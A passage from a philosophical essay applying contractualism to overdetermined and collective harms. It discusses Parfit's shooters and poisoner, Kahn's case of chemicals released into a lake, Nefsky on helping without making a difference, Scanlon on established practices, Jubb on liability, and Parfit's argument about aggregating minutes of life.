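This needs a limit, because the man would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, and Astaire had nothing to do with his death. So Parfit adds that the people who together do a harm are the smallest group whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. X and Y could have prevented the death without Astaire, but neither could have prevented it alone, so they are that group.

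The limit also helps with Parfit's third case. X has again poisoned the man, but this time Y kills him only as an unavoidable side effect of saving someone else's life. Without the poison, Y would have left him alone. The smallest group is therefore X by himself. Parfit calls X the real murderer, even though Y's act killed the man, and thinks Y does what he ought to do. The man drinks the same poison and dies just as quickly in both poison cases, so whether Y belongs to the group depends on what Y would have done if there had been no poison.

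A difficulty arises when more people act than the harm requires. In the earlier example, twenty-five people stepped onto a footbridge that takes twenty to bring down. The boatman's leg would have been safe if any six had stayed off, so there are 177,100 smallest groups that could have prevented the injury. Parfit noticed this difficulty in a rescue case, where five people stand on a platform that needs four, and conceded that his principle needed a further claim.

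Petersson (2018), in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, makes a more basic objection. His example is a journal that rejects a paper if either of two reviewers turns it down, and both have just turned down his. Applied to the shooters, the objection relies on the fact that the story stipulates that each would have shot even if the other had not. If the two shots had not both occurred, one of them still would have, and the man would still be dead. So the pair of shots makes no more difference to him than each shot does. Petersson suspects that phrases like "they together harm me" make us think of accomplices, neither of whom would have acted without the other.

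Parfit assesses harm by comparing what happened with a world in which neither man shoots. Petersson has a point that nothing in the story makes this the natural comparison. But contractualists have their own reason for making it. They ask how people would live if everyone accepted a given principle, and if everyone accepted a ban on shooting people, neither X nor Y would shoot. Elsewhere Petersson asks what makes an act part of a harmful set, if not the difference it makes. A contractualist can answer that the acts belong together because the same principle would permit them.

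### What each man knew

In the 1988 draft where he gave up appealing to what groups do, Parfit distinguished what is wrong given all the facts from what is wrong given what a person has reason to believe. The second sense is the one that matters for blame. He thought that, given all the facts, X and Y acted wrongly together but neither acted wrongly individually. Whether we should blame them depends on what they believed.

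If the timing was a coincidence, each man thought he was ending a life. Each then acted wrongly in the sense that matters for blame, and Parfit saw no injustice in punishing both as fully as successful murderers. He did not think they should share one murderer's blame. If they had agreed beforehand that both would shoot, each made the other more likely to shoot, which was wrong even if the shots themselves made no difference. And if there was any chance that the other man would hold back, each should have held back, since holding back could do no harm and might have saved a life.

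The remaining case is a firing squad whose members have no prior agreement and are each certain that the others will shoot. Here Parfit can only ask about their motives. Perhaps they were obeying orders, or wanted to shield one another from the responsibility of having killed. He says some such motives may deserve blame, depending on the details. That is a weak judgment of someone who shoots a man for money after making sure that another bullet is on its way.

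### Is it wrong at all?

Barry and Øverland, in *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*, take seriously the view that someone who contributes to a harm that would have happened anyway does nothing wrong. In their example, Robinson lives on a small island in a lake. Fifty-one people shovel garden waste into the water, which rises and drowns him, although forty loads would have been enough. Tom, one of the fifty-one, knows all this. A sceptic says that Tom got rid of his waste without making anyone worse off, so Robinson had no claim on him to stop. If we feel otherwise, that may be because we associate such acts with harm, or because people in real life can rarely be so sure that their acts make no difference.

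Barry and Øverland point out a difficulty for the sceptic's view, though they do not try to refute it. Suppose someone could save Robinson in a way that would burden everyone who is shovelling. It seems fair to make them bear much more of the burden than an uninvolved bystander. Similarly, if the shooters' victim could save himself only by setting off a charge that broke an arm of each shooter, he would surely be entitled to do it. The sceptic then has to explain why X's arm is less protected than a passer-by's if X is doing nothing wrong.

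One explanation of the wrong is that each shooter contributes to the death even though neither makes a difference to it. Some legal theorists count an act as a contribution if it is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm. X's shot passes this test because one such set contains his bullet but not Y's. Barry and Øverland think the test counts too many acts as contributions. Suppose Bill and Ben each throw a rock at a window. Bill's breaks it, and Ben's sails through the hole a moment later without touching the glass. On their reading of the test, Ben contributed to the breakage. X's poison would then also have contributed to a death it had no time to cause.

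Their own proposal is that the strength of a person's reason to hold back depends on risk, meaning how bad the outcome is and how likely his act is to be among those that bring it about. If forty of the fifty-one loads cause the flood and Tom's is as likely as any other to be among them, his chance is 40 in 51. If a single load were enough, it would be 1 in 51. They accept that this reason is weaker than the reason against making the difference between life and death. Tom may add his waste if that is the only way to save another person from drowning, but not to help a neighbor tidy her garden.

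This proposal works for X and Y if the two bullets do their damage together, because then each man is certain to be one of the killers. If one bullet will arrive first and do all the damage, each man has a one in two chance of being the killer. If there are instead a hundred marksmen and only the first bullet to arrive will kill, each has a 1 in 100 chance, so the proposal implies that the reason against each shot is only a fiftieth as strong as when there were two. It is odd that adding marksmen should make each shot so much less objectionable.

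The proposal does worse in the poison case. If X knows that Y will strike before the poison can work, X has no chance of being among those who bring about the death, and the proposal gives him no reason to withhold the poison. Barry and Øverland allow that an act like this may be wrong for some other reason, but don't say what it is.

### Making a death more secure

Gunnemyr and Touborg (2022), in *Reasons for action*, offer a reason that does cover the poisoner. Roughly, they hold that a person has a reason to do something if it makes a good outcome more secure, even if the outcome would have happened anyway. Their example reverses the two shooters case, with two people preventing a harm instead of causing one. You and Suzy both notice a problem at a nuclear power plant, and at the same moment you each press a button that would be enough on its own to shut the reactor down. Did you have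 any reason to press yours?

They argue that you had a reason to press, because a disaster would have followed if neither of you had. When people achieve the best possible outcome and could have ended up with a worse one, at least one of them must have had a reason to act as they did. You and Suzy were in the same position, so if one of you had a reason, both did. A parallel argument applies to bad outcomes. The man would be alive if X and Y had behaved differently, and their positions are the same, so both had a reason not to shoot.

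X increases the number of things that would have to change for the man to survive. If only Y shoots, one change would save him, such as a jammed gun. If X shoots as well, it would take two. The same is true of the poison, even if Y is quicker, because the man would still die if Y changed his mind.

Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, adds that the outcome must have been able to go either way within the relevant range of possibilities. It is hard to say which possibilities are relevant. Suppose Y is a fanatic whom nothing could have stopped. If we treat Y's shot as settled, the man was certain to die, and X did not make his death any more secure. If we count it as possible that Y would hold back, we need a reason to do so. According to a summary on PhilPeople, Frank Hindriks objected that the principle is too flexible and that it gives wrong verdicts when people are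 robustly unwilling to act in a certain way. Gunnemyr and Touborg have replied to him.

The account is useful to a contractualist because it identifies something in a single act that the victim can object to. But Gunnemyr and Touborg leave aside how strong such reasons are, and a contractualist has to compare their strengths. If nobody was ever going to stop Y, the extra bullet left the victim only slightly worse off.

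### When the other killer is only waiting

Expected harm works well as a measure when each shooter is unsure whether the other will kill the victim. If Y has a one-in-ten chance of missing, X's shot takes away a one-in-ten chance of survival, which is a serious harm to weigh against any fee. But if Y is certain to hit, the expected harm of X's shot is zero.

Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, argues that the problem is common, though one might object that people are never so certain outside philosophical examples. He discusses acts that somebody else would perform if the first person did not. Unlike Y, this other person is only waiting and may never have to act.

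One of his examples is George, a chemist invented by the philosopher Bernard Williams. George is offered a job in chemical weapons research and knows that another scientist will take it if he refuses. George's contribution isn't small, since his work might do enormous harm. But the same harm would follow if he refused, so the expected harm of accepting is nil. Even if George isn't sure that the other scientist would take the job, the expected harm may still be nil. It's possible that nobody else would take it, but also that whoever did would pursue more dangerous research than George would, and these two possibilities may cancel out.

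Markets produce many such cases. When a scheme caps total carbon emissions and lets firms trade permits, one household's cuts may just free a permit for someone else. Garment makers who pay for safer factories lose orders to rivals who don't. Venkatesh expects the carbon cap to shrink the difference one person can make, but he does not think it makes individual emissions entirely harmless, since not all of them need a permit.

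Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, thinks philosophers should treat cases like George's, where the harm will happen anyway, separately from cases where the outcome is still open. In open cases, she says, we want to know how one person's act can help to prevent a harm that enough people could prevent together. In cases like George's, we want to know why anyone should avoid being a cause of the harm. She groups a shooter whose victim's death is overdetermined with George, and doubts that one answer will work for both kinds of case. A contractualist has some reason to resist the division, since whether the shooters' victim was bound to die depends on which principles the shooters accept.

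### What the victim can say to X

Suppose that X and Y have each accepted $1,000 to kill the man, and that he has a moment to speak before they shoot. He can't truthfully tell X, "You are making me worse off," because Y would kill him anyway. It would be better to object that no acceptable principle permits X to treat him this way, but he would still have to say how a principle permitting it would affect his life.

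The victim can easily reject the principle "Anyone may kill for a fee", because he would lose his life under it, while X would lose $1,000 under a ban. So X proposes a narrower principle, "Anyone may shoot a man for a fee if someone else's bullet is about to kill him anyway." This looks as harmless as the footbridge walker's principle, which applied only when the bridge was going to fall anyway.

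But Y can appeal to it too. If both men shoot, each shot meets the condition because of the other, so the principle permits both and the victim dies. If neither shoots, both men have also complied with the principle. The victim's life therefore depends on what each shooter expects of the other, whereas he would live if both accepted a ban. He can reject the narrower principle because the rest of his life is at stake, while X has only $1,000 at stake. The boatman can answer the walker in the same way, since all twenty-five people on the bridge could use her excuse at once.

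Tort law, under which people claim compensation for wrongs done to them, makes a similar distinction. As Wright (2003) explains, it limits liability when the harm would have occurred anyway *in the absence of any tortious conduct*. A defendant who destroyed a house may be able to argue that a storm would have destroyed it anyway, but under this rule he can't argue that another wrongdoer was about to destroy it.

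X can also argue that Y is a fanatic who would shoot no matter what principles other people accepted. X asks only for permission to shoot people such a fanatic is already aiming at. Since a ban on this would not keep the victim alive, what personal reasons does the victim still have for rejecting the permission?

He can point out that people who rely on this permission will sometimes be mistaken. If they are right 95 times out of 100, each person they shoot loses a one-in-twenty chance of living, for the sake of somebody's $1,000. He can also appeal to assurance. If people have reason to want to be sure that others will stay out of their homes, as Scanlon says, they have far more reason to want to be sure that others will not shoot them. Under X's principle, anyone with one determined enemy would lose that assurance with respect to everybody else. This kind of security concerns what people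 can count on from one another, whereas Gunnemyr and Touborg's concerns how firmly an outcome is in place.

Suppose that X cannot be mistaken, and that everyone knows people will use the permission only when they cannot be mistaken. Assurance then gives no reason to reject X's principle, just as it gave none when a lock let only one torturer reach the button. The man can still object that the principle treats him as fair game because someone else already wants him dead. This objection does not concern how long he lives, and is like the one people have to a rule that disadvantages them because of their race. It seems enough to outweigh $1,000, though it is hard to say how much more it could outweigh.

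In Parfit's third case, the person Y could save would lose their life under a principle forbidding Y to act, while the poisoned man would lose a few painful minutes and perhaps some assurance under a principle permitting it. Those losses probably could not outweigh a life, so the person Y could save has the stronger complaint. Contractualists can therefore agree with Parfit about that case, and with Barry and Øverland that adding to a harm that is coming anyway is easier to justify than causing one.

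### "If I don't, another will"

In a variant of the case, only X shoots, and Y is waiting to replace him. X argues that if he turned the job down, Y would accept it for the same $1,000. Y could say the same about Z. A principle permitting people to kill for a fee whenever a replacement is available would let each of them justify killing by pointing to the next. If they all accepted a ban, no replacement would be available. The victim can reject the permission for the same reason as before, even though only one of them ever fires.

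People who may one day face George's weapons can first raise a similar objection. Every chemist can invoke the principle "Chemists may do this work if another chemist would", and as long as they all do, the work goes on.

In Williams's story, however, the other scientist has fewer scruples than George and would probably do more dangerous work. If he would take the job no matter what principles other chemists accepted, a principle requiring George to refuse would leave the possible victims facing worse weapons and George without a salary. The possible victims would then have reason to want George to take the job. He could justify taking it to them, but only because it is better for them than his refusing. The fact that someone else would otherwise do the work would not by itself give them a reason to want George to do it.

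The garment makers are in a harder position. Suppose one of them improves conditions alone and goes bankrupt, and the orders move to a factory as bad as the old one. A principle requiring owners to improve conditions alone would ruin this owner and do nothing lasting for the workers, so the owner could reasonably reject it. If all the factories had to improve together, none would lose orders to the others, and the workers would be safer. Venkatesh suspects that the answer to such cases is political and collective. The workers' complaint fits that suggestion, because they can reasonably reject a principle that lets every owner use the competition as an excuse while doing nothing to bring about a common standard.

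## Chemicals in a lake: who must hold back when there is no rule

The garment workers could reject a principle that let every factory owner do nothing to bring about a common standard. But that doesn't settle whether an owner should act as if there were a standard while none exists, even though his rivals won't.

Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, examines this kind of problem with an invented case in which ninety people each release a chemical into a lake. Twenty release chemical A, thirty release B and forty release C. Each chemical is harmless alone, but any amounts of all three together react to give off a gas that kills six people. The ninety do not plan this together, and none of them makes a difference to the deaths, because if any one of them had stayed at home, others would still have released enough of the same chemical.

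The six can clearly object to a principle that lets people release whatever they like, but it is harder to say what should replace it. A ban on any one of A, B or C would have saved them, but nobody has chosen which one to ban.

Kahn calls harms of this sort essentially aggregative, meaning that they are collective harms whose contributors have not coordinated. She divides them into three types.

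In a *threshold* case, acts add to some quantity, and harm begins or gets much worse when the quantity passes a certain level. The footbridge that collapses under the weight of twenty people is a simple example. Kahn thinks climate change is a complicated one, with several tipping points whose positions nobody knows.

In an *insignificant difference* case, large changes in the quantity make people worse off but small ones don't, and there is no exact level at which the harm begins. The Harmless Torturers are an example if no single step of the switch adds to anyone's pain, though Kahn admits that philosophers dispute whether such cases exist. She suggests gentrification as a real example. A great many affluent newcomers together price older residents out of a neighborhood, but no single newcomer does, and there is no particular number at which it happens.

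In a *compound* case, such as the lake, different kinds of contribution must combine to cause the harm. The political theorist Iris Marion Young described a real example, in which working-class single mothers in American cities become vulnerable to homelessness. The causes include government rules, zoning decisions, landlords' policies, the choices of businesses and shoppers, and common attitudes.

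### Three candidate duties

Kahn asks which duties people could reasonably reject. She assumes that most people follow moral norms if this isn't too burdensome, and that some don't because they are unwilling or careless or have misunderstood. People can reasonably reject a set of duties only if we have reason, all things considered, to prefer an alternative. She compares alternatives by how fair they are and how much good they do. She does not assume the individualist restriction, so some of her conclusions might depend on adding up different people's burdens.

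The simplest duty would be never to do any kind of act that sometimes adds up to serious harm. It would protect the six, but it would also forbid anyone with money to rent or buy a home in a working-class neighborhood, even if no one else was moving there. Kahn thinks people could reasonably reject this duty as long as some less restrictive one gave reasonable assurance against the harm.

Their objection is stronger when we consider all the occasions together, because small sacrifices add up, as they do for Scanlon's passer-by at the pond. If holding back takes someone ten minutes and the duty applies thirty times a week, she loses five hours a week. A contractualist has to compare those five hours, rather than ten minutes, with what a victim would suffer without the duty.

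Parfit's principle about the smallest group is much less demanding. The twenty people with A are the smallest group who could have prevented the deaths by all acting differently, so only they would have to hold back. Parfit offered the principle as an addition to consequentialism, and Kahn turns it into a rule for people to live by. If everyone follows it, no gas forms, and the seventy people with B and C can carry on as before.

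The remaining candidate rule comes from Julia Nefsky's work. It requires all ninety to hold back as long as it is still open whether the gas will form.

### Helping without making a difference

Why would all ninety have a reason to hold back if none of them can prevent the deaths alone? Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, approached a similar question through voting. She conjectured that many people who planned to vote for Hillary Clinton never imagined that their own ballots might decide the election, but still thought that voting would do something toward getting Clinton elected. Nefsky thinks they were right. She rejects the usual assumption that an act is useless for bringing something about unless it can make a difference to whether it happens.

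Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, sets out the exact conditions. An act can help to bring about an outcome if, at the time, both of these are possible:

- The outcome will fail to occur at least partly because too few people act in this way.
- The outcome will occur at least partly because enough people do.

These conditions give each person a reason to act if the outcome is good, and a reason to hold back if it is bad, even if no one's act is decisive.

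Asker gives an example of an act that doesn't help. Passengers are bailing out a leaking ship with buckets. The ship has pumps that cannot fail and will start automatically just before it is too late. If the passengers clear enough water before the pumps start, each bucketful is part of what keeps the ship afloat. But each is superfluous, because the pumps would have kept it afloat anyway. Without the pumps, a bucketful could help even if the ship would have stayed afloat with one fewer.

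Someone at the lake with a drum of chemical A is like a passenger on the ship without pumps. People may or may not prevent the gas by keeping A out of the water. He therefore has a reason to leave his drum closed, even though the other nineteen may well open theirs. He would have no such reason if he knew that nobody would release B. Kahn similarly allows a person to walk through a fragile wilderness that thousands of walkers would destroy, provided she knows that the thousands aren't coming.

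Nefsky objects that explanations based on expected harm do not cover every case, and that the reasons they supply are sometimes too weak to outweigh a minor convenience. Asker argues that Nefsky's own account, which appeals to helping, has the same two faults. Fanciullo, in *What is the point of helping?*, argues that the account has problematic results in some cases. He adds that if people do sometimes have a reason to act when they seem unable to make a difference, it can't be the one Nefsky identifies.

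A contractualist need not settle this dispute before using Nefsky's conditions to decide which acts a rule should cover. The six want the rule because they are more likely to live if people accept it, whether or not closing one drum counts as helping.

### One defector is enough

Kahn prefers Nefsky's rule to Parfit's, mainly because it is more reliable. Under Parfit's rule, the people with B and C may go ahead, so one drum of A is enough to kill six people. Under Nefsky's rule, the gas forms only if at least one person in each of the three groups breaks the rule.

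How much safer this makes the six depends on how many people comply. Suppose that each person who ought to hold back does so with the same probability, independently of the others, and that everyone permitted to release a chemical releases it.

| Chance that each person complies | Chance of gas under Parfit's rule | Chance of gas under Nefsky's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 18% | 1.6% |
| 95% | 64% | 44% |
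| 90% | 88% | 83% |

Nefsky's rule removes more than nine-tenths of the danger that remains under Parfit's if nearly everyone complies, but it hardly helps if one person in ten doesn't. So Kahn is right that Parfit's rule is fragile, but in her own example Nefsky's is fragile too. Nefsky's rule does better when it is enough for most people to hold back and it doesn't matter much who does.

Kahn also thinks Parfit's rule is unfair to the twenty people with A. They are related to the deaths in much the same way as the other seventy, and they have to hold back only because fewer people happened to bring their chemical. If eleven more people had brought A, making thirty-one, the thirty people with B would have had to hold back instead.

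Parfit's rule gives no answer in insignificant difference cases. If no exact number of newcomers gentrifies a neighborhood, there is no smallest group that could have prevented it by staying away. Even at the lake, a person has to know how many people have each chemical before he can tell whether the rule applies to him. Under Nefsky's rule, he only needs to know that acts like his may contribute to the harm and that enough restraint might still prevent it.

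### Taking the ninety one at a time

Kahn's point about reliability still works if people may not add up their burdens, because each of the six can make it on her own behalf. With 99 percent compliance, a victim's risk of dying is 18 percent under Parfit's rule and less than 2 percent under Nefsky's. The strongest complaint against Nefsky's rule comes from a person with B or C, who would have to dispose of the chemical in some other way. The victim's complaint is stronger unless this would ruin him. Even with 90 percent compliance, Nefsky's rule lowers her risk of death by about five percentage points, which is a lot to give up for somebody else's convenience.

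The individualist restriction helps her. Seventy people have to hold back under Nefsky's rule but not under Parfit's, and the restriction bars them from combining their inconvenience into one large complaint.

The point about fairness is weaker. The twenty have to hold back under both rules. Requiring the other seventy to hold back too helps the twenty only because they are no longer singled out and their restraint is less likely to be wasted. Being singled out can give someone a personal reason to object, but a man with a drum of B could reply that the twenty want to burden him without lightening their own burden. It would be fairer for the seventy to help pay for the disposal of A, though somebody would then have to collect the money.

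The restriction also limits which harms the argument covers. Each of the six stands to lose her life, but strangers who each lose only a cent would have little objection to Parfit's rule, or even to having no rule.

### Holding back enough of the time

Nefsky's rule could still take over people's lives if it applied to every act that might help to cause serious harm. In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky illustrates the difficulty with two invented drivers. Ms. Lavish has an indoor swimming pool, travels constantly and drives her gas-guzzling SUV for fun most Sundays. Ms. Green lives in a tiny apartment, mostly walks, bikes or takes public transit, and occasionally drives her grandmother's old Toyota to the woods to hike. One of Green's trips can produce exactly as much carbon dioxide and pleasure as one of Lavish's. A theory based only on the harm and benefit of each trip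 must therefore condemn both trips or neither. Nefsky finds both results implausible.

She proposes what she calls an imperfect obligation, a duty to avoid such acts enough of the time rather than every time. Lavish violates it and Green doesn't. Contractualists can explain this by how burdens add up for the person who has to hold back. A duty never to drive for pleasure would make Green give up every hike she has to drive to, rather than just one. She can reasonably reject that duty if a duty to keep her emissions low would protect other people about as well.

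At the lake, a duty of this kind would be nearly useless. If each of the ninety holds back on nine days out of ten, independently of the others, the gas still forms on about 83 days out of 100. People can reduce many harms by cutting back, but the lake is safe only when one of the chemicals is missing. Kahn mentions that Nefsky's rule could also be made less demanding by exempting a few people who have strong reasons to act and keeping it strict for everyone else. Her example is a ban on petrol and diesel cars in a city center that exempts people with physical disabilities. But somebody has to decide who qualifies, which is difficult where there is no rule and no one to make one.

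### Building an authority

Suppose that nearly everyone at the lake is conscientious, but each person decides privately whether to hold back. Nineteen of the twenty people with A, twenty-nine of the thirty with B and thirty-nine of the forty with C leave their drums closed. Although eighty-seven of the ninety people have held back, the gas still forms, because one person in each group has opened a drum. The twenty people with A could have prevented this if all of them had held back.

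This is why Kahn thinks people's main duty is usually to help create or reform an authority that can prevent the harm reliably, fairly and efficiently, rather than to restrain themselves. She calls this a duty to collectivize, adapting an idea from the philosopher Stephanie Collins. An authority over the lake could ban A and make the people with B and C share the cost of disposing of A. It would settle which of the three possible bans to follow. Kahn also expects more people to obey a law than an informal norm, because some feel bound by the law and others fear the penalties. Everyone can then be more confident that their own efforts will not be wasted.

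The duty has no fixed list of tasks, so people have to find out what could work and respond to what others are doing. They might sign petitions, join a protest, help a political party win power or start a new organization. Kahn leaves open whether the duty falls on the people who contribute to the harm, those who benefit from it, those able to coordinate or everyone. She admits that coercive authorities have committed great crimes, so people who set up new ones must take care to limit their power.

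One more signature on a petition is also unlikely to make a difference, and Nefsky acknowledges this about political activism in general. A contractualist can answer this objection by testing a principle that lets everyone leave the organizing to others. If people generally accepted that principle, there would be no authority and the six would be in danger, so each of the six could reject it.

But organizing takes time, and the gas may form first. Kahn therefore keeps a version of Nefsky's rule for serious, imminent harms. The six could reasonably reject a morality that required everyone to organize but required nobody to hold back in the meantime. Once a fair and effective authority is in place, people no longer have a duty to hold back, but they must follow the authority's rules and make sure it keeps doing its job.

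### Breaking a rule and having none

Scanlon agrees that people have duties before a rule exists, but he gives established rules a larger role in explaining why acts are wrong. His Principle of Established Practices applies when people need a shared practice to avoid a result that each has strong reason not to want. If people widely accept such a practice, and it is not unnecessarily burdensome or unfair, breaking it is wrong.

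Privacy is one of his examples. People have reason to want it whatever the local customs are. But there are different ways to define what others may watch, read or find out, and people need a convention to settle which one applies.

Scanlon now thinks that most wrongs made of tiny contributions depend on conventions in this way. A single act that breaks an established norm about ozone depletion usually does only trivial harm. It is wrong because it violates a norm that people need to protect them from the harm that all such acts would do together. Similarly, he thinks "What if everybody did that?" is a relevant objection only when many people are holding back because they recognize the problem.

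So if the people around the lake had already accepted a fair ban on A, releasing A would be wrong and releasing B or C would not. As under Parfit's rule, the twenty would have a duty that the seventy lacked, but the duty would come from a practice people had adopted rather than from the number of people in each group.

If there is no such practice, Scanlon thinks people act wrongly when they do nothing to help establish one. They might say that a norm is needed and that they are willing to comply, or start complying in public as an example. He compares this to what the philosopher Immanuel Kant called an imperfect duty, which requires people to take some steps but does not specify which steps or how much they must give up. Scanlon suggests that, at a minimum, it is wrong to give no weight to the need for a norm.

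Scanlon thinks that when there are several ways to prevent a harm and nobody is following any of them, privately adopting one is no better than doing nothing. The eighty-seven conscientious people at the lake, for example, went to as much trouble as people who had agreed on a ban, but they saved nobody. He says the same about cases with one obvious solution, such as not polluting the water, where he thinks it would still be reasonable to reject a principle that let people comply in secret when few others were doing so.

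People who are already doing their share can object too. The passer-by at the pond may have a heavier burden if others don't rescue the children. Scanlon thinks that even if she must keep rescuing them, the burden gives her a reason to reject a principle that lets everyone ignore the need for a fence or a lifeguard.

### What the first victims can say

Suppose the six die before anyone has proposed a rule. The people at the lake have not violated an established practice, so the victims cannot appeal to Scanlon's principle about such practices. Can they complain on other grounds?

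If nobody could have known that the chemicals would react, the victims probably can't object, since nobody had any reason to hold back or to propose a rule. Suppose instead that all ninety people knew. A victim can reject the principle "Anyone may release a chemical if no accepted rule forbids it", because she may die under it, while under a ban each of the ninety loses only a convenient way to get rid of a chemical. She has this objection whether or not people have accepted a ban. Scanlon says that our reasons for objecting when others kill or hurt us do not depend on whether people have accepted principles against it.

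A man with a drum of A has a reasonable reply. If he were sure that nobody else would hold back, a duty to do so alone would burden him and save no one. Like the garment maker who improves his factory alone and loses his orders, he may be able to reject that duty if holding back would be a great burden. But this reply does not apply to easier steps, such as calling a meeting or telling the other eighty-nine that he would stop if they did. If all ninety had accepted a duty to do that much, they would probably have agreed on a ban in time. The victim's life was at stake and these steps would have taken him only an evening, so her complaint is very serious even though he broke no rule.

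This allows a man to campaign for a ban every evening and pour chemical A into the lake every morning. Nefsky objects to explanations with this kind of gap. For example, if people should send water to Parfit's thirsty men because it expresses solidarity, they could express solidarity just as well by holding up a banner. Similarly, a duty to work for a rule does not by itself explain why the campaigner should not pour the chemical into the lake today.

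He should keep his drum closed, at least if doing so is only a small burden, for two reasons. First, few people will believe his offer to comply if he goes on pouring, and Scanlon counts public compliance as a way of showing good faith. Second, he usually can't be certain that somebody else will release A, and if nobody does, his drum will kill six people. If he would lose his livelihood by keeping it closed, and he has good reason to think that others will release A anyway, he may be entitled to continue while he tries to get the others to agree. He would have to try hard, because the victims' lives are at stake.

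### Who pays afterwards

The victims' families may also want to know who should cover the costs of the deaths. Jubb's contractualist answer, in *Contribution to Collective Harms and Responsibility*, is to share the costs in whichever way faces the weakest individual objection.

Jubb thinks whether someone should pay is a separate question from whether he did wrong. It isn't wrong to leave a dog in the back garden for an hour, but if the dog gets out and destroys the neighbor's washing, its owner should pay for the damage. A person who wrongly destroys a very expensive art collection may not have to pay for all of it, if doing so would leave him unable to support himself or choose his own work.

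Contributing to a harm does not always make people liable for it either. Jubb imagines a supermarket that opens in a neighborhood and sells more goods at lower prices than the existing shops. Many residents switch to it, the small shops close, and their owners may fall into poverty. Everybody who switched contributed to this. But if shoppers had to compensate the shopkeepers, they could avoid such debts only by tracking the effects of everything they bought. Jubb thinks this is too much to ask when the whole society can share the cost through a safety net.

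Jubb reaches a different conclusion about factories that discharge waste into a river and seriously harm the people downstream. The owners can control their waste at a reasonable cost, and presumably they dump it to save money. If other people paid for the damage, the owners would have good reason to continue. Jubb therefore thinks the owners should pay, in proportion to how much each factory discharged.

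Jubb bases the shares on what people could control, not on what each contribution turned out to cause. If the factories discharge four times as much waste as it takes to kill all the fish, no factory can avoid paying by showing that the fish would have died without its waste. Jubb treats members of a firing squad in the same way. Organized groups are more difficult, because a concentration camp guard who is so incompetent that he makes the camp less effective is still liable. Jubb thinks that in such cases the guard's role and intentions matter more than what he contributed.

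The people at the lake are more like the factories. Suppose the deaths cost $900,000 and all ninety people released the same amount. If only Parfit's twenty had to pay, each would owe $45,000. Jubb's reasoning suggests that all ninety should pay $10,000 each. Charging each group a third of the cost, on the ground that the gas needs all three chemicals, would make each person's share depend on how many others brought the same chemical, which nobody at the lake controlled. A person with A would owe $15,000, and a person with C only $7,500.

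People are liable in this way only if it is generally known that acts like theirs can cause this kind of harm, since otherwise they could not control what they might be liable for. Jubb thinks they can be liable without having broken an accepted rule, or even having done wrong. The families of the first victims may therefore have a claim against the man who campaigned for a ban while he kept pouring chemicals into the lake, even if he was entitled to do both. That claim is doubtful if he could have stopped only by giving up his livelihood, because Jubb holds contributors liable only when they could have avoided contributing by giving up fairly little. For the same reason, Jubb doubts that people are liable as contributors for all of their greenhouse gas emissions.

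## One minute taken from each of a million people, again and again

Each of the six people who died at the lake could object on her own behalf to the acts that killed her. Someone who loses only a minute has much less to object to, even if a million other people lose a minute too. In *Justifiability to each person*, Parfit (2003) gave a short argument that such losses still matter.

Suppose we can either give one person another year of life or give a million other people another minute each. A minute seems too trivial to weigh against a year, however many people would get the extra minute. Parfit discusses the view that benefits this small fall below a "triviality threshold" and so never outweigh a large one, which he calls plausible but false.

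A year contains 525,600 minutes, so a minute for each of a million people adds up to about 1.9 years. Contractualists can reply that no single person would live those 1.9 years. Parfit therefore repeats the choice until somebody would. In a community of a million people, the choice comes up a million times. Each person could have the year on one occasion and a minute on each of the other 999,999.

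| What we do every time | Extra life for each person | In years |
|---|---|---|
| Give one person the year | 525,600 minutes | 1 |
| Give everyone else a minute | 999,999 minutes | about 1.9 |

If we always help the person with the most at stake, everybody ends up with nearly eleven months less life than if we had always given out the minutes. The argument also applies to pain. If we always spare one person a year of pain rather than each of the others a minute, everybody suffers for 1.9 years instead of one.

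Denying that a single minute has any value doesn't seem to avoid the problem. *Aggregating the Right Moments* (2017), a blog post about the same choice, points out that nothing significant could happen in a nanosecond, but someone who lost all her nanoseconds would have no life left. It expresses doubt that moments could be worthless one by one and valuable together, and suggests that goods like this come in degrees or have thresholds. Either way, a person who gets 999,999 extra minutes has more to enjoy than a person who gets 525,600.

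### Counting all the turns

Pairwise comparison goes wrong here when it is applied to one choice at a time. A year outweighs a minute in every comparison, but after a million such choices everybody is worse off.

Contractualists can avoid this by testing principles. If everyone accepts a principle of giving the year to the one, each person gets a year, compared with 1.9 years if everyone accepts a principle of giving out the minutes. Anyone can reject the first principle because she herself would get less time under it. Her objection counts only her own minutes, so it meets the individualist restriction.

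The number of people matters in this argument only because it determines how often each person goes without a minute. In a community of 100,000, a policy of always giving out the minutes would give each person 99,999 minutes, or about ten weeks, so everyone would do better if the year always went to the one person. With more than about 525,600 people, everyone would do better if the minutes were always given out.

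It also matters that everybody takes both positions. Scanlon makes a similar point about a case of Parfit's in which Grey could give White many more years of life by donating an organ, at the cost of a few years of his own. Under a general duty to donate, anyone might turn out to be in either position, so it isn't enough to compare Grey's loss with White's gain. White could not count on keeping the organ either, since someone else might benefit from it more. Scanlon thinks this weakens White's objection to a principle that lets Grey keep his organ. People who consider both positions may still reasonably disagree about organs, but they have little to disagree about when the choice is between 1.9 years and one year.

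### When people do not take turns

This reply depends on the same people both gaining and losing over and over. Suppose that only the thousand people with a rare heart condition can ever gain the year. Each of the million others loses a minute a thousand times, or less than seventeen hours in total. A contractualist who counts every application of the principle will still favor the patients, since each of them gains a year and no one else loses even a day. A utilitarian will point out that the others lose about 1,900 years in total, while the patients gain only 1,000. Many people would side with the contractualist.

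This is harder when the gains are small and the losses fall on different people each time. Suppose a policy gives one person an extra hour of life and takes a minute from each of a million people. We follow it a thousand times, and no one loses out more than once. A thousand people each gain an hour, about six weeks in total, and a billion people each lose a minute, about 1,900 years in total. As with the strangers who each lost a cent, counting every application doesn't help, because nobody loses more than a minute.

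The reply also fails when the choice comes up only once. Parfit's argument might still seem to apply, because each act in his series looks just as wrong as the others, and a single such act would have the same effects. Some acts do become wrong only through repetition. Eating one slice of cake is fine, but eating fifty at a sitting isn't, because the fiftieth slice does more harm after the other forty-nine. Someone's lost minute doesn't get longer because she has lost others. A contractualist can answer that people object to principles, and that a principle burdens them more the more often others act on it. But then, when the choice comes up only once, none of the million people has an objection larger than the loss of one minute.

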